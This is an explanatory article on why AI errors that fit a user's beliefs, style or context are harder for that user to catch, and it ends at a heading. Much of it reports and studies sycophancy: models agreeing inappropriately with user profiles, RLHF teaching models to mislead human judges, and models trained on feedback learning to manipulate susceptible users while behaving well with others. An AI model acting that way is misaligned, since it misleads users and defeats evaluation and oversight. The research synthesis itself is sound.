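# Why errors tailored to a user's own patterns are harder to catch

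## What is a tailored error, and who is expected to catch it?

A tailored error is a mistake in an AI system's output that fits the particular person using the system. The mistake may fit that person in its content or its wording, and it need not be intentional. Such errors matter more now that AI assistants personalize their answers using information about the user, such as stored memories, a profile or past conversations. The user is often the only person who checks the output, and might miss a mistake that matches their own beliefs, habits or wording more easily than a generic error, which is unrelated to who is asking. Few studies have tested this directly, and much of the case rests on evidence from related questions.

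Suppose a psychology researcher has run a trial of a new treatment with 340 participants. The difference between the treated and control groups was not statistically significant, a phrase this researcher habitually reads as "no effect". An assistant with months of the researcher's notes drafts a summary, in which it gives the sample size as 430 and says the treatment had no effect.

Both statements are wrong. The researcher will probably catch the first, because they recruited the participants and have typed 340 many times. The second is what they would have written anyway, so it doesn't conflict with anything they remember. A statistician from another department would notice the problem with "no effect" but miss the 430, because they wouldn't know how many people took part.

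The mistake in "no effect" is easy to miss because the wording is so close to the correct statement, which is that the trial did not find an effect. A nonsignificant result means only that the data would be unsurprising if the treatment did nothing. The trial might have estimated an improvement of 3 points, with a plausible range from 1 point worse to 7 points better. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit worth having. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that an effect existed and the study had missed it. The exact figures depend on how the statements are classified, and the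 coders initially disagreed on about a fifth of them.

This habit is common, which complicates the example. The assistant may have picked up the phrase from published articles in its training text rather than from the researcher's notes. A colleague may well share the habit and miss the sentence too, so "a stranger" in the comparison has to mean someone without the habit.

### Three kinds of fit

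An error can fit a user's style, personal context or beliefs. A draft fits the researcher's style when it has their clipped sentences and favourite abbreviations. It fits their personal context when it draws on facts about their life and work, such as a particular trial or deadline. It fits their beliefs when it asserts something they already believe.

The first two correspond to a distinction in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) between two kinds of personalized advice. Style-based personalization adapts how the AI communicates to the user's preferences or personality, and context-based personalization uses information about the user to adjust the framing and emphasis of the advice. In an experiment on choosing stocks that varied the two separately, only the context-based kind reliably moved people's choices, which is a good reason to distinguish them. The experiment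 did not include a further dimension, agreement with the user's opinions.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes fit in belief, where personalized models answer factual questions in line with the user's history instead of the truth. This overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. In a September 2026 essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou want assistants to store preferences about tone, length and format separately from beliefs and earlier conclusions.

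One sentence can fit the user in all three ways. "The treatment had no effect" may match a researcher's style, concern their own trial and state their own view. But fit with personal context can also make an error easier to catch. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about memory in ChatGPT, describes a user who has come home from a trip and asks where to get take-out. Working from an outdated memory, the assistant lists restaurants in Singapore. The user will notice this closely tailored error at once, though a stranger would see nothing wrong with the list. If tailored errors are harder for the user to catch, the difficulty probably comes mostly from fit with the user's beliefs, and perhaps from fit with their style.

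### What the claim asserts

The idea that tailored errors are harder to catch combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that personalization produces such errors. An experimenter can test this by asking a model the same question with and without the user's information and counting the mistakes that favor the user's views. Another is that these errors are more persuasive. Testing that requires showing people tailored and untailored versions of the same falsehood.

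The last part of the claim is that this user notices tailored errors less often than a stranger would. Testing this requires showing both people tailored and generic errors. The claim holds if the user catches fewer of the tailored errors than the stranger does, with no similar gap on the generic ones. A low catch rate (the share of a model's errors that the checker notices) is not enough, because the user may be a careless reader or the errors may be hard for everybody.

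These claims need not be true together. The researcher in the example already believes that the treatment did nothing, so the sentence doesn't change the researcher's mind. An experiment that measures changes of mind would record no persuasion, but the error would still go into the published paper.

Generic errors can also be hard to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper on AI systems that carry out safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model on human approval leaves its errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is the same worry applied to reviewers in general instead of to one user. They also argue that AI systems will make "alien" mistakes unlike any a human would make, such as naming a test file in a way that tips off the model under test, and that reviewers may struggle with those as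 well. Both arguments are theoretical, but they suggest that resemblance to the user is only one thing that can hide an error.

### Two ways for an error to get through

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can also describe how someone checks a draft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI. Each statement in the draft is either right or wrong, and the checker either accepts it or objects.

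| | Checker objects | Checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is wrong** | Hit: changes 430 to 340 | Miss: leaves "no effect" in place |
| **Statement is right** | False alarm: "corrects" an accurate date | Correct acceptance: leaves the date alone |

Two separate things determine how many errors get through. Sensitivity is how well the checker tells wrong statements from right ones. The acceptance threshold is how readily it accepts a statement, right or wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems as reviewers, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the threshold, which it calls the criterion, as where the reviewer draws the line between them.

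*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for a person correcting AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong statements that the checker corrects and FA the share of right statements that the checker wrongly changes. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, d′ is sensitivity and c is the threshold. With these definitions, a higher c means that the checker objects less readily, so the acceptance threshold is looser. Invented figures for a long draft with 100 wrong and 100 right statements show how the two work.

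| Checker | Wrong statements caught | Right statements changed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| After sensitivity falls | 65 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| After the threshold loosens | 65 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

In both of the lower rows, 35 errors get through instead of 20. The two rows differ only in their false alarms, so we can't tell which change has taken place from a study that reports only catch rates.

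Telling a checker to be stricter works when their threshold has loosened, because they can still see the errors. When their sensitivity has fallen, being stricter also means changing many correct statements. The checker in the middle row would have to change about 35 of them to get back to 80 catches. If a researcher doesn't know that a nonsignificant result leaves room for an effect, a reminder to read carefully won't help them catch a mistaken "no effect", but a statistics lesson, a second reader or the plausible range printed beside the sentence might. A researcher who does know this, but accepts the sentence because the draft sounds like their own notes, may need only a reason to stop and check.

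The threshold can move without a visible change in performance. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked without AI, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller call performance "identical" across the groups, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish that. Participants with more relevant knowledge had higher sensitivity, but knowledge did not predict where they set the threshold. The recommendations were not personalized, so it is an extrapolation to expect the same or a larger shift when the advice fits the user.

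A looser threshold is also not always a mistake. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best policy is to object once the evidence is β* times likelier if the statement is wrong than if it is right, where

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If the values and costs balance, β* is 19 when one statement in 20 is wrong and 99 when one in 100 is, so it is sensible for a user to grow more lenient with a reliable assistant. But users estimate how often an assistant is wrong from the errors they notice. A researcher who catches every wrong number and no wrong inference will underestimate the error rate and set the threshold too high. That would follow from the formula, though Benk and Miller's experiment did not test it.

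### How assistants assemble personal context

Staiman and Zhou explain that when a user makes a request, personalized systems often add the user's saved memories, instructions, earlier conversations and files to the text the model processes. They do not usually retrain the model on one person.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* as of late October 2026. It selects what seems relevant and does not search the whole history for every response. A background process also condenses many conversations into a running summary of the user, a form of memory profile. The user may see a list of sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out some of what shaped the response. The researcher could check that list and still not learn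 whether "no effect" came from their own notes.

Anthropic's assistant Claude saves individual topics during a conversation and keeps a separate memory for each project, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default it does not store information about politics, religion or health, but it does store professional context and working style, which could easily include a habit of reading statistics a certain way. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a team that explains once how it defines its metrics, after which every quarterly presentation uses those definitions. Presentations would presumably use a mistaken definition too, until someone edited the memory entry.

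Google describes a similar step for its assistant Gemini, which checks whether custom instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with an answer. Users with this feature can also regenerate a reply without personalization, according to a Google help page from March 2026. They can use this to make a rough version of the with-and-without comparison.

### Why the user seems the best checker

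The user is an obvious choice to check all this. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) compares the information available from automated logs and from people in a controlled task. The logs held exact times and a complete record of actions, which people remembered only in part, but only the people could report the intent and strategy behind those actions. The study's designers created some of this gap deliberately, but *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes the same point more generally: people supply tacit context, intentions and local constraints that the machine's data lack. An outside reader therefore cannot tell if a draft misstates why the researcher ran the trial.

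Knowing one's own facts and aims is enough to catch the 430, but not "no effect", where the checker makes the same mistake as the draft. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) discuss this problem for doctors who work with language models. They argue that a second checker reduces error only insofar as it fails differently from the first. In their worked example, the doctor errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. The authors suppose that both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, and in those cases neither can correct the other.

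Personalization could increase that overlap, since Amoei and colleagues expect independence to erode when the model conforms to the person. They cite a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, in which the model reproduced the doctor's whole list of diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, against 3% when it answered first. The doctor's list may have been right, so reproducing it doesn't necessarily mean repeating an error, but a model that has seen the user's answer is still a poor source of a second opinion.

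The user may take it for one all the same. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out the cost for a person who treats the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. Write τ₀ for the precision of what the person knew beforehand, τ_H for that of the person's own evidence and τ_A for that of the AI's, with T as their sum and λ as the degree of overlap. The expected loss is then

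1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The second term is the loss added by the overlap, part of which comes from counting the same evidence twice. If all three precisions equal 1, the person's expected loss is 1/2 without the AI and 1/3 with a fully independent AI. With an AI that only repeats the person's own evidence (λ = 1), it rises to 5/9, which is worse than not asking. In this case, asking the AI reduces the expected loss only when λ is below 0.75. An assistant that builds its summary from the researcher's notes could raise or lower the expected loss, depending on how much it adds from other sources.

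## How does a model come to make errors that fit one user?

A model can make an error that fits one user by drawing on a belief in the user's latest message, a memory profile, a trait it has guessed, or the user's own text and code. Training also contributes, because developers reward models for responses that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of a response because it agrees with them.

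*When Personalization Misleads* gives a formal version of the comparison with and without the user's information. Write x for the question, u for the history and y* for the correct answer. The model gives each possible answer y a probability, p(y | x, u) with the history and p(y | x) without it. A personalization-induced hallucination is a case where

argmax p(y | x, u) ≠ y* and argmax p(y | x) = y*

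where argmax picks out the likeliest answer. In other words, the model gets the question right without the user's history and wrong with it.

The "no effect" in the psychology researcher's summary counts under the definition only if the model would have described the result correctly without the researcher's notes. The definition also covers some errors that are not tailored, since the wrong answer doesn't have to match anything the user believes. One way to check whether an error fits the user is to substitute a different user and see whether the error changes.

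The researchers attribute these errors to a shift in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Adding the user's history, u, to the input, x, shifts the activations by v = h(x, u) − h(x). The researchers argue that this shift overlaps with the direction that carries factual knowledge, so the history can change an answer's facts as well as its tone. As evidence, they report that the history moved the model's representation of its answer further when the answer became false than when it stayed true. This is fairly weak evidence about the cause, because an answer that has changed contains different words, which would produce some of that gap anyway.

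### A belief in the prompt

A model's errors come to fit one user most directly when the user tells it what they think. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models often abandoned correct factual answers when a user replied "Are you sure?". Models also agreed more often with users who stated their position in the first message than with users who objected afterwards, and more with a belief stated in the first person than with the same belief attributed to someone else.

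The belief can also come from an earlier conversation. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a short memory about the user that pointed to a wrong answer before a neutral factual question. For example, the memory might say that the user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the question might be whether it is. All three models in this test became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the misleading claim rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

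Nearly a quarter of that model's answers matched the misleading claim even without the memory. Xiang and colleagues chose common misconceptions, which presumably appear often in training text. An error of this kind would fit many other people as well as the user.

### A profile of the user

Jain and colleagues studied what happens when the model has a record of real use. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI model, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault, all cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking. They rewrote these so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and ended each with some version of "Was I wrong?".

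Five models answered with no context, with a participant's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. Another model judged each answer, which counted as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 sampled answers.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
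|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the user's information. They could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, which may work differently.

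These answers probably weren't fitted to each student. Having a more accurate picture of a participant's personality did not make the models agree significantly more. Conversations unrelated to the participant also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Much of the effect could therefore be a general leniency that any user would get.

A second experiment gives better evidence of fit. Participants rated how closely explanations of US policies reflected their own political views, without knowing which explanation drew on their conversations. On average, the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. But the better a model could infer a participant's politics, the closer its explanations came to that participant's views. Compared with no understanding, a very accurate inference moved the rating by a quarter to half a point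 on a four-point scale. This pattern suggests fit because a model has to infer a user's opinion to reflect it. However, an explanation that leans one way is not necessarily wrong.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the profile from the conversations more carefully. They tested 13 models with a profile of ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences, with passages retrieved from invented past conversations, with both, and with neither. A judge model scored how well each answer avoided drifting toward the user's preferences, with 100 as the best score. The average across the models was 86.9 with neither, 67.3 with the conversations, 30.9 with the profile and 25.3 with both. The paper reports the overall fall as 61.7%, but this is a fall in points on the judge's scale, which doesn't directly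 measure factual accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who favored A now favored B, and 94.8% of the answers flipped to the opposite side. They also reran 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers, with 20 different kinds of user information. Only 5.5% depended on a specific profile, while 57.8% showed a general tendency toward sycophancy. These results are compatible if models tend to side with almost any user and the profile determines which side they take.

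Agreement is sometimes correct, however, and a score for drift toward the user does not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only cases where a model endorsed a claim that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw such agreement on behalf of a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models with different material in front:

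| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the matching user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long conversation revealing a user's personality, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long, impersonal conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| Matching profile, then the impersonal conversation | +2.42 points |
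| Matching profile, then the matching user's conversation | +3.53 points |

A mismatched profile had little effect, so the mere presence of a profile in the prompt cannot explain the 7-point effect. Conversations, however, raised agreement even when they came from another user. Personal talk seems to make models more agreeable whoever is talking, whereas a profile has to match the user. The profile also had less effect when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated it from the question. Many assistants add stored information again with each request, which may keep it closer to the question than it was in that condition.

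The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a model from 2024. Without any profile, the rates already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The three models with the largest profile effects in Jain and colleagues' study are from 2025 and have since been superseded. Newer models can still be affected. GPT 5.1, the newest in that study, showed no significant change, but the later GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 without a profile and 10.3 with one in Wang and colleagues' test. None of these studies tested the models that the leading companies released in the autumn of 2026.

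Fewer experiments measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues rewrote questions from standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge as chat messages, then asked three models to answer them with and without a user profile. The answers should not depend on who is asking, and adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%. A profile seems to affect a model's opinions and advice far more than its arithmetic.

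*When Personalization Misleads* reports a larger loss in a simulation of learning. Small language models, with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, played users who did not know the answer to a question. They talked to a larger model until they thought they had learned it, and then answered. The learners were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher drew on a user's history than when the same teacher did not. This shows that the teachers gave worse information when they used the history, but not how much of it a person would absorb, since a person might doubt the answer or look it up and a small model may repeat whatever it is told.

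### What a memory leaves out

A memory profile is much shorter than the conversations behind it, so the memory system has to leave out most of what was said. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems leave out the wrong things. For each of a set of questions on science, medicine and everyday morality, the researchers generated a conversation in which an invented user asserted a related misconception. The assistant corrected the user, who usually held on to the belief. The researchers then gave a model the original question, along with either the whole conversation or the memories that one of three commercial systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it.

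They looked at questions that the model had answered correctly with no context, and counted how often it switched to the specific wrong answer that the user's misconception supported. This is stricter than the definition of a personalization-induced hallucination, because the error must also lean the user's way. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Switches on science and medicine | Switches on moral questions |
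|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The top row measures noise, since a model sometimes changes its answer when nothing else has changed. The other four models also changed their answers to moral questions more often with every memory system than with the whole conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 16.2% to 69.8%.

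One of the medical questions, for example, asked which lifestyle factors do not confound comparisons between the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters. The invented user, who analyzes dietary studies, insisted that smoking habits are much the same across dietary groups. The assistant replied that they often differ and that the analysis should account for them. Mem0 stored the user's belief and their experience with such studies, but not the assistant's reply. With that memory, the model changed its correct answer to the one the user's belief implied. When the researchers replaced the memory with a summary of both sides of the exchange, the model kept the correct answer.

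The choice of what to keep seems to matter more than the compression itself. Summaries of various lengths produced only about half as many switches as the extracted memories, with no steady trend by length. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had conceded the point during the conversation. This suggests that the memories drew mainly on what the user said and little on the assistant's replies. A researcher who reads a correction without acknowledging it could therefore leave the misconception in memory with nothing to contradict it.

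Missing corrections do not explain every switch, because the model also switched when Zep's memories of the smoking conversation contained both the user's claim and the assistant's advice. Presentation also had an effect. Switches on moral questions rose from 12.6% when the researchers supplied the full conversation in a plain format to 21.4% when they used the same format as for memories. Memories can also move the model from a wrong answer to the correct one. When the invented user had been right and the model initially wrong, this happened 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and 38% to 43% of the time on science and medicine questions.

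The figures for moral questions need some caution as evidence about errors, because the "correct" choice is the one that most people in an earlier survey endorsed. In one example, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and running away counts as the wrong answer. The question asks what "the user" should do, so a model that follows the user's stated principle may be answering reasonably. The results for science and medicine are easier to interpret, and the increase for GPT-5.2 was only 1.5 to 2.7 points in those areas. Memories had no meaningful effect on a set of mathematics problems that the model already nearly always got right. Memory-induced errors may therefore be most common on questions where the model was already less certain, such as how to interpret an ambiguous result.

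### Traits the model guesses

Memories can also contain things that the user never said. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, typically a job and a hobby or two, and asked for something personal, such as a birthday gift idea, a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. A judge model sorted every claim about the person by whether the three facts supported it. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or had no basis. The rate was 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest models in any of these studies.

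The tasks account for some of this. Describing a person's apartment from their job and hobby requires making things up, and 58% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported, compared with 27% for gift ideas. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and cite the evidence, the judge rejected under 5% of the inferences. They also counted a claim as unsupported even if it happened to be true.

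Guesses become more of a problem when a system stores them. In a small pilot with two invented people and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes grew from about 18 to 125. The researchers had told the models to retain earlier attributes, so the growth is not surprising, but no model withdrew a guess because of later evidence. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it even after the person described their first trip to a big city for fun.

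A model seems more likely to make errors that a user will overlook when it has guessed correctly about that user. In Jain and colleagues' study, political explanations moved toward participants' views only when the model had guessed those views accurately. If the guess is wrong, the model fits its answer to somebody else, and a user who sees advice for an urban professional may well notice that it doesn't suit them. But if an assistant correctly infers from a researcher's notes that they consider the treatment useless, it could slant a summary that way, and the conversation would contain no explicit statement of that belief to warn either of them.

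### Copying the user's text and code

An assistant can reproduce a user's mistakes without any model of the user's beliefs. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text that contains an error often continues with more errors of the same kind. This tendency is useful when a researcher wants a new paragraph to match the rest of an article, but if the article already contains three mistaken uses of "no effect", the assistant may add another.

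Programming provides the best evidence, because researchers can run the code to see whether it works. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Dinh and colleagues gave models half-finished programs with a small change that could cause a failure. A single such change cut one model's success rate by more than half.

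These experiments do not quite show that a model copies a programmer's habits. The researchers planted the bugs, and a program with a faulty beginning can fail even if the model adds no bugs. The models are also several years old and far weaker than current coding assistants, which can run a program and repair what breaks. But this does not catch mistakes that leave the program running. If a researcher's old scripts always drop participants with missing data, a new script in the same style will run without an error message and may bias the result in the same way.

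### Training on approval

One likely reason a model gives way to the user's view instead of correcting it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the assistant to write responses that the second model scores highly. If people prefer agreement, the assistant may learn to work out what the user thinks and go along with it. The same habit then leads to different errors for different users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when a bias in preference data carries over to the second model's scores and then to the assistant's behavior.

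People have only a modest preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between responses. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and were often largest where agreement was appropriate. The exceptions depended on who was judging. When a user had made an unjustified moral claim, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators for a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one. A model could still overgeneralize from such data by learning that agreement in general is rewarded, even if people liked only correct agreement.

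Developers also use AI judges to score responses during training, and the judges' instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The difference was consistent but small. The researchers had also chosen these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

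In a well-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Several changes went out together, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

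Training a model on human approval could also teach it to make errors that people fail to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long passages and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passage questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

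Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed these results in 2026. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it very easy for the model to earn reward without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not question the general argument that optimizing for human feedback gives a model incentives to mislead people. Until someone repeats the other experiments with a sound setup, the percentages in the 2024 paper are poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. Even if the results held up, they would show that training makes errors harder for people in general to catch, not for one particular user.

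*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is the study that comes closest to showing that training can lead a model to target particular users. Williams and colleagues trained a model on the approval of simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful behavior, such as encouraging a bad habit or falsely reporting that a booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the users would reward such behavior, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest, so an evaluation on typical users would have missed the problem.

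The users in that study were simulated by language models, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward manipulation. The behavior also differs from a mistaken "no effect" in a summary, because the model exploited a user's readiness to approve and did not need to share the user's beliefs. But the training included no instruction to treat users differently. The model learned to do so because it could identify the susceptible users and earned more approval by manipulating them. A memory profile would give a deployed model far more information to distinguish its users, though no experiment has yet trained a model on real people's approval while giving it their profiles.

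## Why do familiar, easily read statements seem true?

A user who checks an assistant's draft doesn't look up every sentence. Many sentences pass because they seem right, and one reason they do is that they are easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. It includes perceptual fluency, which is how easily the reader makes out the words, and conceptual fluency, which is how easily the reader grasps their meaning. An answer assembled from a user's own notes should be easy for that user in both ways, which might explain why the user misses a tailored error that a stranger would notice.

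A statement can be easy to read because it uses clear type or short words, because the reader has read it before, or because it fits what the reader already knows. Readers seldom work out which of these is the reason. When judging whether a statement is true, they tend to take the ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes from something irrelevant such as the type.

### Repetition and legibility

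Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students a list of 60 claims and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. The claims, on subjects such as politics and sports, all sounded plausible, but few students would have known the answers. There were three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in all three. The average rating of these statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others stayed about the same. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

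Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies of the illusory truth effect. People rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones (d = 0.50), and 0.39 standard deviations truer than they had rated the same statements the first time. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the record, and estimated the effect at 0.37 after correcting for this. A shift of that size won't make an absurd claim believable, but it could lead readers to accept a statement they were unsure about.

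Repetition does much less to make a statement seem true if people judged its truth when they first encountered it. The effect was then only 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 0.42 when they had done something unrelated, such as rating how interesting the statement was. Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. Repeated statements that came with a sign that they were false, such as a correction, ended up seeming slightly less true than new ones (−0.18), while those that came with a sign that they were true seemed more true than new ones (0.70).

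A researcher who wrote "no effect" in their own notes believed that claim when they first wrote it. The closest match in these experiments is probably the statements presented as true, so the familiarity effect may be unusually strong when an assistant repeats the phrase. But participants in these studies did not write the statements themselves.

Repetition probably works partly by loosening the acceptance threshold. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) analyzes people's answers and response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a limit for "true" or for "false". Repetition made people lean toward "true" from the start. When the analysis included reading time, evidence for "true" also built up faster. In the meta-analysis, false statements gained 0.33 and true ones 0.46, but the difference was not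 significant. If both gain about equally, repetition loosens the threshold and changes sensitivity little.

The evidence is much weaker when the ease comes from how a statement looks. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in dark blue or red and others in harder-to-read colors such as yellow. People judged the less legible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the legible ones somewhat more often. This result is important for the theory because nobody had seen the statements before, but the effect was small, at about d = 0.13.

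High contrast between text and background may not make a statement seem truer at all. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, but contrast had no effect on whether they judged the statements true. After pooling their results with those of earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. This is also a reason to doubt that printing a draft in a less legible font would make its reader more careful.

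The evidence that wording affects belief is also mixed. *Judging fast and slow*, a study of truth judgments under time pressure, lists earlier findings that people believe rhyming statements more than unrhymed ones and concrete language more than abstract language, but describes repetition as the strongest and most reliable source of the effect. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*, could not reproduce the concrete-language finding in two preregistered experiments. These mixed results matter for errors that fit a user's style, because style is a matter of wording.

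### When the reader knows better

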